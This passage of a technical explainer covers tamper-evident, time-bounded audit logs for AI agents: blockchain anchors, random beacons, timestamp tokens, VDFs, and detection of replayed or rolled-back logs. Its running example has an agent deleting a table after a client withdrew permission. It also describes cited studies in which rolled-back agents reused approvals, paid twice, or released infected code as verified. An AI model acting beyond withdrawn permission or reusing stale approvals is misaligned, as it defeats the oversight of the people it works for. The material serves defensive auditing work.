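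4. A miner includes the transaction in a block. The block's 80-byte header contains the root of another Merkle tree, built over all the transactions in the block.
5. The recorder asks the calendar server for the missing steps and adds them to its proof.

The finished proof is a list of instructions, such as "append these bytes" or "hash the result". The verifier starts with the hash of the log head, follows the instructions, and should arrive at the root in the block header. To connect a new log head to an old block, a forger would have to find an input that gives a chosen SHA-256 hash, which nobody can feasibly do.

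One transaction can cover any number of hashes, so users share its cost. The verifier doesn't need to contact or trust the calendar server, since the server can't put a hash into a block that already exists. A calendar server can lose or ignore a request, though, so using several is sensible.

The proof also has no signing key that someone could steal and no certificate that could expire. It does depend on SHA-256 staying secure for as long as anyone relies on the proof. Fassbender notes that if researchers learned to create pairs of inputs with the same hash, proofs made before then would still be sound. If they learned to match an existing hash, someone could pass off a different log as the one anchored in the block.

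### How precise a block's time is

Each block header contains a time that the miner chooses. Bitcoin's rules allow some freedom:

- The time must be later than the median of the times in the previous 11 blocks.
- It must be no more than two hours ahead of the clock of each computer that checks the block.

If the last 11 blocks have correct times and came ten minutes apart, their median is the time of the sixth-newest block. The next block comes about an hour after that one, so its miner can date it almost an hour too early. Unusually long gaps between blocks allow a larger error. A block can also have an earlier time than the block before it. Fassbender gives the example of block 156114, whose time is about two hours earlier than its predecessor's.

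As with a timestamp authority, a fast clock only loosens the bound on the latest time the log head could have been created, but a slow clock makes that bound false. A verifier who reads 14:30 in a block header therefore shouldn't conclude that the log head existed before 14:35. A margin of a few hours would be more cautious.

The wait for a block is another problem. Fassbender timed three batches in August 2026, and they took 6, 44 and 113 minutes to reach a block. Even with the shortest wait, a root submitted at 14:33 would reach a block at 14:39, four minutes after the client withdrew permission and too late to help the operator in the database dispute. Anchoring would be much more useful against an operator who rewrites its log the following week.

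### A draft standard for Bitcoin anchors

Fassbender, who also runs anchoring services, wrote the document alone as a proposal, and it is not yet an IETF standard. It is designed for SCITT log services, whose operators would otherwise control both the evidence and its dates. A service can anchor individual statements, the root of its whole log, or both.

The draft treats the block's position in the chain as the proven fact and the miner's time as additional information. A valid proof shows that the data existed before block number *H*, which can settle some disputes without any clock. If both sides recorded which block was newest at 14:35:00, and the root is in that block or an earlier one, the root existed before the withdrawal.

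The verifier has to check that the block belongs to the valid chain with the most computation behind it, and that at least five more blocks follow it in that chain. Looking up the header on a website isn't enough, even if a second website shows the same header, because their agreement doesn't prove that miners did the work. If the verifier can't complete these checks, the result is "unverifiable", which the draft keeps separate from "invalid". An auditor should make the same distinction, because a missing internet connection isn't evidence of forgery.

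Fassbender also warns that a bare root doesn't show which log it came from. If two different roots appear in Bitcoin, they could belong to two agents, or to the same log on two different days. To make conflicts visible, the draft recommends that the operator anchor a small record containing the root, the log's name and size, and a reference to the previous record, but it doesn't define the format.

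The software does not fully implement the draft. Fassbender acknowledges that neither of the two services he runs checks for six blocks yet, and that the verifier they publish takes headers from a single website. Under the draft's rules, the verifier's result should be "unverifiable".

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote their prototype recorder in about 1,500 lines of Python. For each tool call, it records the proposed action, the safeguards that evaluated it, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources and software the agent used and any other agent that delegated the task. It does not record the model's reasoning.

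The recorder puts the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then combines the batch's root *M<sub>t</sub>* with the result for the previous batch:

*R<sub>t</sub>* = *H*(*M<sub>t</sub>* ‖ *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where ‖ means joining the two values. If someone removes a whole batch, the next value no longer fits. The recorder sends *R<sub>t</sub>* to a *smart contract*, a small program that runs on a blockchain. The contract stores it with the batch number, the sender's address, a link to the previous value and the block's time.

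To measure what each layer contributes, the researchers started with plain logging and added one layer at a time. They altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and recorded how often the verifier noticed:

| Version | Median time per entry | Bytes per entry | Edits and deletions found | Reordering found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
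| Structured entries | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchors | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to plain logging. The paper gives the added overhead as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures are totals. Preparing and signing a blockchain transaction takes longer, and the slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds. The recorder could prepare and sign transactions in the background.

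The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. This implies that the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes after changing an entry. A real intruder could do so, and could also rebuild the Merkle trees if the only copies of their roots were on the same machine. The perfect scores without anchors therefore depend on the verifier having trustworthy roots.

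A *fork* is a second version of the log that matches the first up to some point. Forks were detected only by checking against the anchors, because both versions are internally consistent. For this test, the researchers anchored one version, created the other with a separate recorder, and compared its roots with the anchored ones. Every batch from the forked part had a different root.

The researchers also estimated what anchoring 100,000 entries would cost. They compared Ethereum itself with a *layer-2* chain, which processes transactions more cheaply and later records them on Ethereum. The windows assume one entry per second:

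| Entries per batch | Compromise window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

At this rate, 100,000 entries represent almost 28 hours of work, so the layer-2 costs are small for most uses. The paper says that windows of less than a minute are practical at $2.30, but the window at that price is 100 seconds. A 50-second window costs twice as much. The window lengths also exclude the time the chain takes to accept a transaction.

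The researchers projected the costs by measuring how much computation 100 transactions needed on a test network, then multiplying it by assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. The workloads were synthetic except for 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, on which the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. The researchers didn't measure any competing method, such as timestamp tokens.

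For the database dispute, a layer-2 anchor with a 100-second window would probably have been early enough. But many layer-2 chains rely on a single *sequencer*, a server that orders transactions and timestamps each block. Until the chain has recorded the block on Ethereum, the client must trust the company that runs the sequencer.

### Does a blockchain remove the need for prior agreement?

Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that only a blockchain lets the parties verify a log without first agreeing on whom to trust. They argue that a timestamp authority or a transparency log requires both sides to already accept the organisation running it, whereas anyone who has the log entry and its proof can check it against a blockchain. They recommend the cheaper methods when the parties have already agreed on an auditor or a service.

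The claim is plausible if the only question is whether a particular root existed by a certain time. A client who distrusts every company the operator suggests can still check a Bitcoin header independently. But the client doesn't always have to agree to a timestamp authority either. EU courts presume that a qualified timestamp is accurate, even if the client never accepted the provider. A blockchain anchor has no such presumption.

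The claim is weaker when the client also needs to know that there is only one version of the log. The verifier has to know which contract and which sender's address belong to the recorder. If two anchors from that address have the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But an operator could anchor different logs from two addresses and, once a dispute begins, reveal only the address whose log suits them. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues have the operator announce the contract and the address separately, for example in a signed document. The client needs that document before the dispute, so the parties still have to arrange something in advance.

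They also concede that the parties must arrange separately to store and disclose the log itself. Brömme takes a more modest view, using a blockchain as one example of a record outside the control of those who run the agent. He accepts that timestamp authorities or transparency logs could fill the same role under different assumptions.

### Delays, outages and lost logs

An operator can withhold an anchor, just as it can delay a request for a timestamp token, so the contract should set a schedule for anchors too. With a public ledger, the client can check for missing anchors itself, without seeing any log entries. Someone has to monitor the ledger, because it won't send an alert when an anchor is missing.

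Gaps can also have innocent causes, such as an offline calendar server or a layer-2 chain that has stopped accepting transactions. The compromise window then grows until the recorder can submit the waiting roots. Many layer-2 chains let users submit a transaction through Ethereum if the sequencer fails or refuses to process it. The operator may prefer that the agent hold off on dangerous actions until anchoring works again.

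A block can drop out of the chain if two miners extend it at nearly the same time, because the network eventually keeps only the branch with more computation behind it. A proof that leads to the discarded block then fails, even though the log is genuine. Waiting for six blocks makes this unlikely. The block with the anchor counts as the first, so the recorder has to wait for five more, which takes about 50 minutes. The recorder should keep the earlier provisional proof until then.

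The order of anchors in a ledger may also differ from the order of the agents' actions. If several agents anchor their own entries, fees and network delays can put a later action first. Brömme therefore recommends giving events sequence numbers and linking them by hash before anchoring them.

A ledger can't restore a lost log. If the operator deletes the entries and nobody else has a copy, the root shows that some log existed but not what it contained. Losing an OpenTimestamps proof file is almost as bad, because nobody can tell which of the many hashes in Bitcoin covers the log. The operator can give the client encrypted copies of the entries and proofs as it goes along, and hand over the key if there is a dispute.

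### Personal data

Nobody can delete personal data from a public blockchain, so operators should publish only hashes. A hash can still reveal its input if the input is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that an entry contains one of 1,000 customer names can hash all 1,000 versions and compare the results with the published hash. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this. The timing of the anchors may still show when an agent was busy. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that combining a log with related databases could reveal the order in which a company did its work.

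Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder encrypts the contents of each entry and stores them outside the ledger. It derives a key for each batch from a master key, and a key for each entry from the batch key. The operator can therefore give an auditor the keys to three entries without revealing the rest. But if a court forces the operator to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch.

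The operator can make data unreadable by destroying the keys, but deleting one entry's key isn't enough. Anyone with the batch key can compute it again, and anyone with the master key can recreate the batch key. To erase one customer's data, the operator would have to encrypt the entries it wants to keep under new keys and destroy the old ones, including the master key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the operator keeps the data, and on whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

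## Challenges and random beacons that show the earliest possible time

Timestamp tokens and anchors show only that an entry existed by a certain time, so the client can't use them to refute the time of 14:32:07 in entry 4,217 or to detect entries that the operator prepared in advance. For example, an operator whose contract requires an hourly safety check could write all 24 entries in the morning and get a genuine token for one of them each hour.

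The remedy is to put a value into the log that nobody could have known before a certain time. Bennett (2003), in *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication*, compares this to a kidnapper photographing a hostage with that day's newspaper, since nobody could have taken the photograph before the newspaper came out. Bennett calls this a past time bracket, which sets the earliest possible time, and calls the postmark on an inventor's sealed envelope a future time bracket, which sets the latest.

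For video, Bennett proposed lighting the scene with a pattern that depends on the unpredictable value, so that a forger would have only seconds to render a convincing fake. Text is much easier to fake, because a program can draft an entry days ahead and add the value at the last moment. The value therefore sets an earliest time for the finished entry, but not for its wording or the action it describes.

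### Challenging the recorder directly

The client can supply the unpredictable value itself:

1. At 16:00:00, the client's server sends the recorder a fresh 128-bit nonce.
2. The recorder writes the nonce into its next entry, number 5,000.
3. It hashes the entry and sends back the new log head.
4. The client's server receives the log head at 16:00:02 and keeps it.

The client can confirm that the recorder wrote entry 5,000 between 16:00:00 and 16:00:02, whatever the operator's clock showed. The hash chain also shows that every later entry was written after 16:00:00 and every earlier entry existed by 16:00:02. The nonce has to go into the log itself. If the recorder only signs it next to an old log head, the reply shows that the recorder is online but not the earliest time any entry could have been written.

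A court can't rely on the exchange as easily as the client can. If the client sent the nonce at 15:50 and claimed to have sent it at 16:00, the log would look the same. The client can reduce this problem by getting a signed receipt from the operator for each challenge. Both sides also have to be online, so if the agent works overnight, the client needs a server that sends challenges all night.

Some agent software already uses private challenges to check that a reply is new. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* describes a handshake in which one agent sends another a 16-byte freshness nonce. The second agent must include the nonce in its signed reply, and the first rejects a reply with the wrong nonce and ignores any cached result. This check doesn't date the second agent's log.

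### Public random beacons

A *random beacon* is a public service that issues unpredictable values at fixed times. The recorder fetches a value and writes it into the log, and a verifier can check the value years later. One beacon can serve any number of logs, and the verifier doesn't have to be online when the recorder writes the entry.

NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a prototype beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST numbers, dates and signs each value and includes a hash of the previous one, so NIST can't change an old value unnoticed. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) specifies the format, which was still a draft in January 2025. *OConsent* (2022), a design for recording people's consent to the use of their data, uses NIST's values to show that an event happened after a particular minute.

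Another beacon, drand, belongs to the League of Entropy, a voluntary consortium whose members have included Cloudflare and the Swiss university EPFL. According to drand (2023), its quicknet service started in August 2023 and publishes a value every three seconds. *Drand Quicknet Verification* explains that each member holds a share of a secret key and that the members together sign each numbered round. Anyone can check the signature against the group's public key, and as Cloudflare points out, each round has only one valid output. Because rounds come at fixed intervals, the round number also gives the scheduled time. A verifier therefore needs no archive of old values if the recorder has saved the signature and the round number.

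The hash of a recent Bitcoin block also works as a beacon, since nobody knows it before a miner finds the block. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) cites an analysis that establishes a minimum unpredictability for Bitcoin's block headers. But a miner can date a block about two hours ahead, which would make the earliest possible time too late. A verifier should therefore subtract at least two hours from the block's stated time unless it has better evidence of when the block appeared.

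*(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018) describes a way to use a TSA's timestamps to establish when Bitcoin blocks appeared, to within about ten minutes. A user hashes the newest block header with a random value, has the TSA timestamp the result, and commits to the timestamp token in a later block. Without the random value, a hostile miner could predict the commitment and leave that transaction out of its blocks.

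An operator that already uses a TSA may not need a beacon. *A Web of Blocks* (2018) points out that any record referring to a signed timestamp must be newer than the timestamp. If the recorder copies each minute's token into the next entry, the token's time is the latest possible time for the entries before it and the earliest possible time for those after it. But both limits then depend on one organisation, and anyone who steals its key can falsify both.

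| Source | New values | Who must be online during writing | Who can check later | Who could know a value early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | Whenever the verifier sends one | Recorder and verifier | Mainly the verifier who sent it | The verifier and anyone it tells |
| drand quicknet | Every 3 seconds | Recorder and beacon | Anyone | Enough members acting together |
| NIST beacon | Every 60 seconds | Recorder and beacon | Anyone | NIST, or an intruder in its systems |
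| Bitcoin block hash | About every 10 minutes | Recorder and Bitcoin network | Anyone | The miner, until it publishes the block |
| TSA token | On request | Recorder and TSA | Anyone who trusts the TSA | The TSA, or a thief with its key |

### When a beacon leaks its values

Bennett considers leaks a beacon's main weakness. Outsiders can detect changes to a beacon's old values, but a beacon that leaks tomorrow's values to an accomplice looks normal. With tomorrow's 14:36 value, an operator could complete an entry today that appears to date from after 14:36 tomorrow. Late publication doesn't cause this problem, because an entry containing the 14:36:00 value is still newer than 14:36:00 even if the value comes out at 14:36:20.

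On quicknet, the message that members will sign in a future round is known in advance. This lets people encrypt a file so that nobody can open it until that round's signature appears. It also means that if enough members colluded, they could sign next year's rounds today. NIST's beacon depends on a single organisation, although NIST (2020) says the format allows it to mix in publicly verifiable randomness from outside, as further assurance that the values are fresh.

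Bennett's solution is to combine several independent beacons bit by bit, so that the result is unpredictable if at least one of them is honest. Each beacon first publishes a hash of its next value, which stops the last one to publish from choosing its value after seeing the others. For a log, it is simpler to write all the values into the same entry. Suppose an entry contains drand's value for 14:36:03 and NIST's value for 14:36:00. If at least one beacon is honest, the entry is no older than 14:36:00, the earlier of the two times. The beacons don't have to commit to their values first, because a log, unlike a lottery, can use biased values as long as nobody knew them early.

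*Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) proposes a beacon whose values could be proven unpredictable without trusting the quantum device that produced them. Each value depends on the previous ones and on any public data the operator adds. The operator could still run the device ahead of schedule and leak the results, unless the added data included something fresh.

### The three freshness methods of RFC 9334

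The IETF's *RFC 9334* covers *remote attestation*, in which one machine sends another signed statements about itself, such as which recorder software it is running. The receiver has to know that a statement is not an old one. There are three common methods:

| Method | How it works | Who needs a reliable clock | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The sender includes a signed time | Sender and receiver | Many secure enclaves have no trustworthy clock |
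| Nonce | The receiver sends a random value and the sender signs it with the statement | Receiver | Each check takes an extra exchange, and the receiver has to remember its nonces |
| Epoch identifier | A distributor regularly sends everyone a new value, and the sender includes the latest | Distributor | An attacker can delay or drop the values |

A random beacon that many recorders share works much like an epoch identifier. The receiver usually accepts the last few identifiers, so that a slow network doesn't make a new statement look old. But an attacker who delays the identifiers on their way to the receiver can make an old statement look new. An intruder who has broken into the recorder could then present a statement from before the break-in as current.

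A nonce shows that the sender signed the statement recently, but the values in it could be much older. The IETF gives a way to limit their age:

age ≤ (time of check − time nonce sent) + (time signed − time value obtained)

The receiver measures the time between sending the nonce and getting the check, but relies on the recorder to report how long before signing it counted its entries. If the check arrives two seconds after the nonce was sent, and the recorder reports that it counted its entries 30 seconds before signing, the count is at most 32 seconds old, but only if the reported 30 seconds is correct.

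*Epoch Markers*, an IETF draft by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), defines formats for epoch identifiers, including times, counters and random values. Anyone can guess the next value of a counter, so an entry containing only a counter could have been written before the epoch it names. To show the earliest possible time, the recorder also has to include the distributor's signature.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that if an epoch is too long, a machine can prepare a statement while it is in a good state and release it later. If the epoch is too short, receivers may reject statements from distant machines as out of date. Birkholz and colleagues also describe combining a marker shared by many machines with the verifier's own nonce, which makes each reply unique.

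### Server nonces in RFC 9449

Agents often log in to online services with OAuth access tokens, which work like temporary passwords. The IETF's *RFC 9449* defines DPoP, a method that ties a token to a private key so that someone who steals only the token can't use it. For each request, the program making it uses that key to sign a short proof containing the web address, the type of request, a unique identifier and the time.

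The client chooses the time in the proof, so whoever controls the client can sign proofs in advance and date them for later use. In the IETF's example, a bank employee prepares proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, where the bank's audit controls don't apply. A harness administrator could do the same with an agent's key.

A server can prevent this by issuing a nonce:

1. The client sends a request without a nonce.
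2. The server rejects it and supplies an unpredictable nonce.
3. The client signs a new proof that contains the nonce and tries again.
4. The server accepts the proof only if it issued that nonce recently.

Once the server has given a client a nonce, it must reject proofs without one, or an attacker could leave the nonce out. The nonce can also contain the server's time, so a wrong clock on the client doesn't matter. The client can use the same nonce for several requests, because the server recognises repeated proofs by their identifiers.

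If the database server had issued the deletion request's nonce at 14:35:40, the harness could not have signed the DPoP proof before then. However, the signature does not cover the request body, so the proof would show that somebody with the key called the deletion address, but not necessarily which table they asked the server to delete.

### How narrow the interval can be

Suppose the recorder writes a new beacon value into the log every *B* seconds and gets a timestamp token every *T* seconds. It writes an entry at time *t*. The latest beacon value already in the log was published at time *E*, and the next token shows that the entry existed by time *L*.

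- *E* is at most *B* seconds before *t*, plus the time it took to fetch and write the value.
- *L* is at most *T* seconds after *t*, plus the time it took to get the token and an allowance for the TSA's clock.

The width of the interval is therefore at most

*L* − *E* ≤ *B* + *T* + *d* + *a*

where *d* is the sum of the delays and *a* is the total allowance for clock error. Without those two terms, some possible schedules give these results:

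| Beacon value in the log | Timestamp token | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 seconds (drand) | Every 10 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Every 3 seconds (drand) | Every minute | 63 seconds |
| Every minute (NIST) | Every minute | 2 minutes |
| Every 3 seconds (drand) | Every hour | 1 hour and 3 seconds |

The average interval is about half as wide, because most entries come some time after the last value and some time before the next token. Shortening the longer of the two periods helps most. A three-second beacon makes little difference if the recorder gets a token only once an hour.

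Logging each drand value as a separate entry would add 1,200 entries an hour, possibly more than the agent itself produces. The recorder can instead include the latest value as a field in each ordinary entry.

*Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), which is about making fake online identities expensive, also bounds the earliest and latest times a proof could have been made, but it adds a deadline. A beacon value opens a time slot, and a proof counts only if a public log receives it before the slot closes. A verifier has to trust the log not to backdate its receipts, but can rely less on any single log by requiring receipts from *k* of *n* independent logs. An operator and its client could agree on a similar deadline for records of high-risk actions.

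### Dating entry 4,217

Entry 4,200 of the agent's log contains a drand value published at 14:36:00. At 14:37:05, a TSA with an accuracy of one second signed a log head that covers everything up to entry 4,260. The client's auditor can now date entry 4,217:

1. The drand signature is valid and the round number corresponds to 14:36:00, so the recorder completed entry 4,200 after that.
2. The hashes from entry 4,200 to entry 4,260 match, so entry 4,217 is newer than entry 4,200 and no newer than entry 4,260.
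3. The token is valid, so entry 4,260 existed by 14:37:06.

Written as times:

14:36:00 ≤ *t*<sub>4200</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>4217</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>4260</sub> ≤ 14:37:06

The recorder wrote entry 4,217 between 14:36:00 and 14:37:06, not at 14:32:07. The entry was therefore written at least a minute after the client withdrew permission. The deletion itself could have happened before it was recorded, but the operator has to explain the earlier time of 14:32:07.

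A clock that was slow by a constant amount, which the operator might blame, can't explain the times in both entries 4,217 and 4,218 unless the recorder copied the second time from the client's notice. To show 14:32:07 when the recorder wrote entry 4,217, the clock would have to be between 3 minutes 53 seconds and 4 minutes 59 seconds slow. Entry 4,218 has the time 14:35:00. If the same slow clock supplied that time, the recorder wrote entry 4,218 at 14:38:53 or later, after the TSA had signed a log head covering it.

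### What a cheating recorder can change

A dishonest operator would try to avoid leaving such clear evidence. Suppose the recorder really wrote entry 4,217 at 14:36:20. It could have chosen an older beacon value, waited longer for a token, or both:

| What the recorder does | Interval for entry 4,217 | Does it rule out 14:32:07? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the 14:36:00 value and gets a token at 14:37:05 | 14:36:00 to 14:37:06 | Yes |
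| Uses the 14:32:00 value and gets a token at 14:37:05 | 14:32:00 to 14:37:06 | No |
| Uses the 14:36:00 value and gets a token at 14:50:00 | 14:36:00 to 14:50:01 | Yes |
| Uses the 14:32:00 value and gets a token at 14:50:00 | 14:32:00 to 14:50:01 | No |

All four intervals contain 14:36:20. The recorder can't include a value before receiving it, and the TSA can't sign a log head that doesn't exist yet. Using an older value or a later token only widens the interval. To get an interval that excludes the true time of writing, the operator would need a leaked beacon value or a token with a false time.

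With a wider interval, the operator can keep the dispute open but can't prove its own account. Proof would require a latest bound before 14:35:00, which the operator can't get for an entry written at 14:36:20.

The verifier should first find the narrowest interval that the log supports, using the newest beacon value in or before the entry and the earliest token that covers it. Whether that interval is too wide depends on the question. For example, an interval from 15:00 to 17:00 is enough to show that the recorder wrote the entry after 14:35. If the interval includes the disputed time, the verifier should report that the order is undetermined. The midpoint is not a best estimate, because the recorder may have chosen both ends. The time written in the entry is still only the operator's claim.

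If the interval is wider than the agreed schedule allows, the verifier should also ask the operator why. A beacon outage would be a good explanation, and the verifier can check for one by looking for the same gap in other logs. A gap only around the disputed action is suspicious, though it doesn't prove that anyone backdated the entry. The contract can make the operator bear the consequences of an unexplained gap, which removes the incentive to create one.

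### Verifiable delay functions

A *verifiable delay function* (VDF) takes a long series of steps to compute, and doing several steps at once doesn't speed it up much. The usual method is to square a number repeatedly, since each squaring needs the previous result. The output comes with a short proof that anyone can check quickly. A recorder that runs a VDF between log entries can show, without contacting anyone, that some time passed between them.

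Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, timed a verifiable delay function (VDF) on an Apple M4 computer. A million steps took about 7 seconds, or about 142,000 steps per second, and checking the proof took about 12 milliseconds. If the fastest machine available to a cheater can do *v* steps per second, *n* steps take at least *n*/*v* seconds. Specialised hardware may be faster than the test computer. On a machine ten times as fast, the million steps would take about 0.7 seconds.

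The proof doesn't show when the computation happened. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova point out that anyone can choose a message, compute its proof and release both much later. A timestamp added at release dates only the release. The input has to contain a fresh value from outside to rule out computing the proof in advance. If the input contains the beacon value for 14:36:00, the output can't exist until *n*/*v* seconds after 14:36:00, which makes the earliest possible time slightly later.

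VDFs are more useful for making a long log slow to forge. *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions* (Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner, 2019) describes a way to timestamp records without an outside party. An attacker can backdate records further the longer they have controlled the system and the faster they can compute the function. According to slides from the Dutch research institute CWI, a record forged *A* hours ago must appear less than *α* × *A* hours old, where *α* is the attacker's speed advantage. With a machine three times as fast, an intruder who took over a day ago can forge records that appear up to three days old.

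This protects well against an operator who wants to invent six months of history overnight, but poorly against one who wants to backdate by four minutes. If the operator starts rewriting its log at 14:36:00 and has to present it at 15:00, it needs to produce almost 28 minutes' worth of VDF output in 24 minutes, which a machine 16% faster than the recorder could do. If the operator has a week, a machine 0.04% faster is enough.

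*Witnessd* (2026) combines VDFs with OpenTimestamps and RFC 3161 tokens. Each proof covers about a million squarings, is about 5 KB and takes 40 operations to check. The squarings use a large number whose prime factors must stay secret, because anyone who knows the factors can skip most of the work. The verifier therefore has to trust whoever generated the number. VDFs based on class groups avoid this problem.

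All of these designs assume that nobody finds a faster method. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) showed that parallel computation could speed up a family of proposed VDFs, contrary to their designers' assumption. According to *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Ethereum's cryptography researchers do not currently recommend using VDFs within Ethereum. The attacked functions differ from the repeated squaring in Witnessd, but quantum computers threaten both. *Papercraft* (Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) notes that quantum algorithms break every practical VDF known so far, and it implements a lattice-based alternative.

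A recorder with an internet connection can get narrower intervals from a beacon and a TSA than from a VDF, with fewer assumptions and without keeping a processor busy. A VDF is more useful for an agent that works offline for days, such as one on a ship. The recorder could start with a beacon value in port and get a token on return. The VDF proofs would limit how much of the log the operator could have made up in the last few hours before the ship's return.

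## Detecting replayed, outdated and rolled-back logs

A log with valid signatures and correct dates can still mislead, because someone can present a genuine record in the wrong place or after newer records have replaced it. Checking signatures won't detect this, so someone outside the operator's control has to keep earlier information about the log and compare it with what the operator presents now.

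| What happens | Example | Main defence | What somebody must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| One receipt serves for two actions | The approval for one deletion accompanies another | A receipt that names the exact action | Which receipts the agent has already used |
| An old log head passes as current | At 16:00 the auditor gets the head from 14:31 | A nonce signed with the head, or a maximum age | The nonce and the newest head so far |
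| A restored agent writes a second history | The agent goes back to entry 4,100 | A counter that can't go back, or a witness | The highest entry count and its head |
| Copies of an agent share one identity | Two agents each write an entry 4,217 | A separate identity for each copy | Which copy has which identity |

### One receipt for two actions

A receipt is a signed statement that somebody approved, checked or carried out an action. Suppose the client signs a receipt that says only "table deletion permitted". The agent deletes one table in entry 4,190 and another in entry 4,217, attaching the same receipt to both, and the signature is valid each time.

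The approval should therefore name the agent's run, the task, the entry's sequence number and a hash of the exact request. A verifier can then see that the approval belongs to entry 4,190. If the client can't know the sequence number in advance, it can put a unique identifier in the approval instead, but the database must keep a list of identifiers it has already accepted.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested servers with and without a list of used approvals. In their scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent uses the approval. An employee then rewinds the agent to just before it used the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. A server that checked only the approval's signature accepted the reused approval in both trials, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

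A rollback can also leave a safety check's result attached to a different version of the files from the one checked. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Safe to Resume?* with Hermes, a general-purpose agent. The agent removed malware from a code repository, and the cleaned version passed a scan. A rollback then restored the infected files but kept the scan result, so the agent released the infected version as verified. If the scan result had included a hash of the scanned files, that hash would not have matched the restored files.

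Many online services guard against accidental repeats by checking for request identifiers they have already received. This fails if the model generates a new identifier after a restore. In Zheng and colleagues' simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A safer approach is for the harness to derive the identifier from the approved task. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a gateway that detects the repeated operation and returns the earlier result, though this works only if the receiving service supports it.

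### An old log head presented as current

At 16:00 the client's auditor asks for the current log head and gets the one from 14:31:50, which covers entries up to 4,216. The auditor can rule out a stored copy of an earlier reply by sending a nonce and requiring one signature over the nonce, the log head and the number of entries.

This stops an intruder who can copy old replies but can't use the recorder's key. A dishonest operator has the key and can sign the old head with the new nonce. The auditor should still keep the reply, because in it the operator states that the log had 4,216 entries at 16:00. If the operator later produces an entry 4,217 dated 14:32:07, that entry contradicts the reply. A head from 14:40 that covers 4,300 entries also contradicts it, if the client already holds one.

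A verifier that can't get a live reply can reject any head older than a *maximum age*. It should measure the age from the newest beacon value in the log, not from a timestamp token, because the operator can get a new token for an old head at any time.

If the verifier accepts heads up to three minutes old, one made at 14:31:50 can pass as current until about 14:34:50. A lower limit shortens this period, but a brief network delay can then make the verifier reject a genuine head.

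### Heartbeats

If a log ends at 14:31:50, the agent may have stopped work, or somebody may have cut off the rest. To distinguish these cases, the recorder can write an entry called a *heartbeat* at fixed intervals, even when the agent is idle, and a closing entry when a run ends normally. Each heartbeat should contain a new beacon value. Otherwise, the operator could prepare heartbeats in advance.

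The recorder must also send the log head and entry count to a witness each time. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package for logging agents' activity, which relies on such a witness to expose deleted entries.

Suppose the recorder sends a heartbeat at the start of every minute, and the witness tolerates two missed ones and raises an alarm at the third:

| Heartbeats stop | Missed heartbeats | Alarm | Time unnoticed |
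|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 14:31:00 | 14:32, 14:33, 14:34 | 14:34:00 | 180 seconds |
| At 14:31:50 | 14:32, 14:33, 14:34 | 14:34:00 | 130 seconds |
| Just before 14:32:00 | 14:32, 14:33, 14:34 | 14:34:00 | 120 seconds |

In general, with a heartbeat every *P* seconds, a tolerance of *m* missed heartbeats and an allowance of *g* seconds for slow delivery, a cut-off log goes unnoticed for at most

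(*m* + 1) × *P* + *g*

With *g* = 5 seconds, the limit here is 185 seconds. It applies only if someone is watching the heartbeats as they arrive. If the client checks the witness's records once a week, the cut can go unnoticed for a week.

A shorter interruption raises no alarm. If heartbeats arrive at 14:32:00 and 14:35:00 but not in between, the gap covers all 173 seconds between the claimed deletion and the withdrawal, and the operator could use that time to decide what entry 4,217 should contain. The operator could also skip two of every three heartbeats all day, so the witness should limit the total number of missed heartbeats as well as the number missed in a row.

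A power failure, a broken network connection and an operator who switches off the recorder all produce the same gap in the log. When the connection returns, the recorder can send the entries it wrote during the gap, but a dishonest operator could have invented them. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for programs that restart after a crash. If an attacker replaces the disk with an older version while the machine is off, the program can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash.

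Heartbeats also don't reveal whether a running recorder left out an individual action. Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the entries it receives, but they don't promise that every event reaches it.

### An agent restored to entry 4,100

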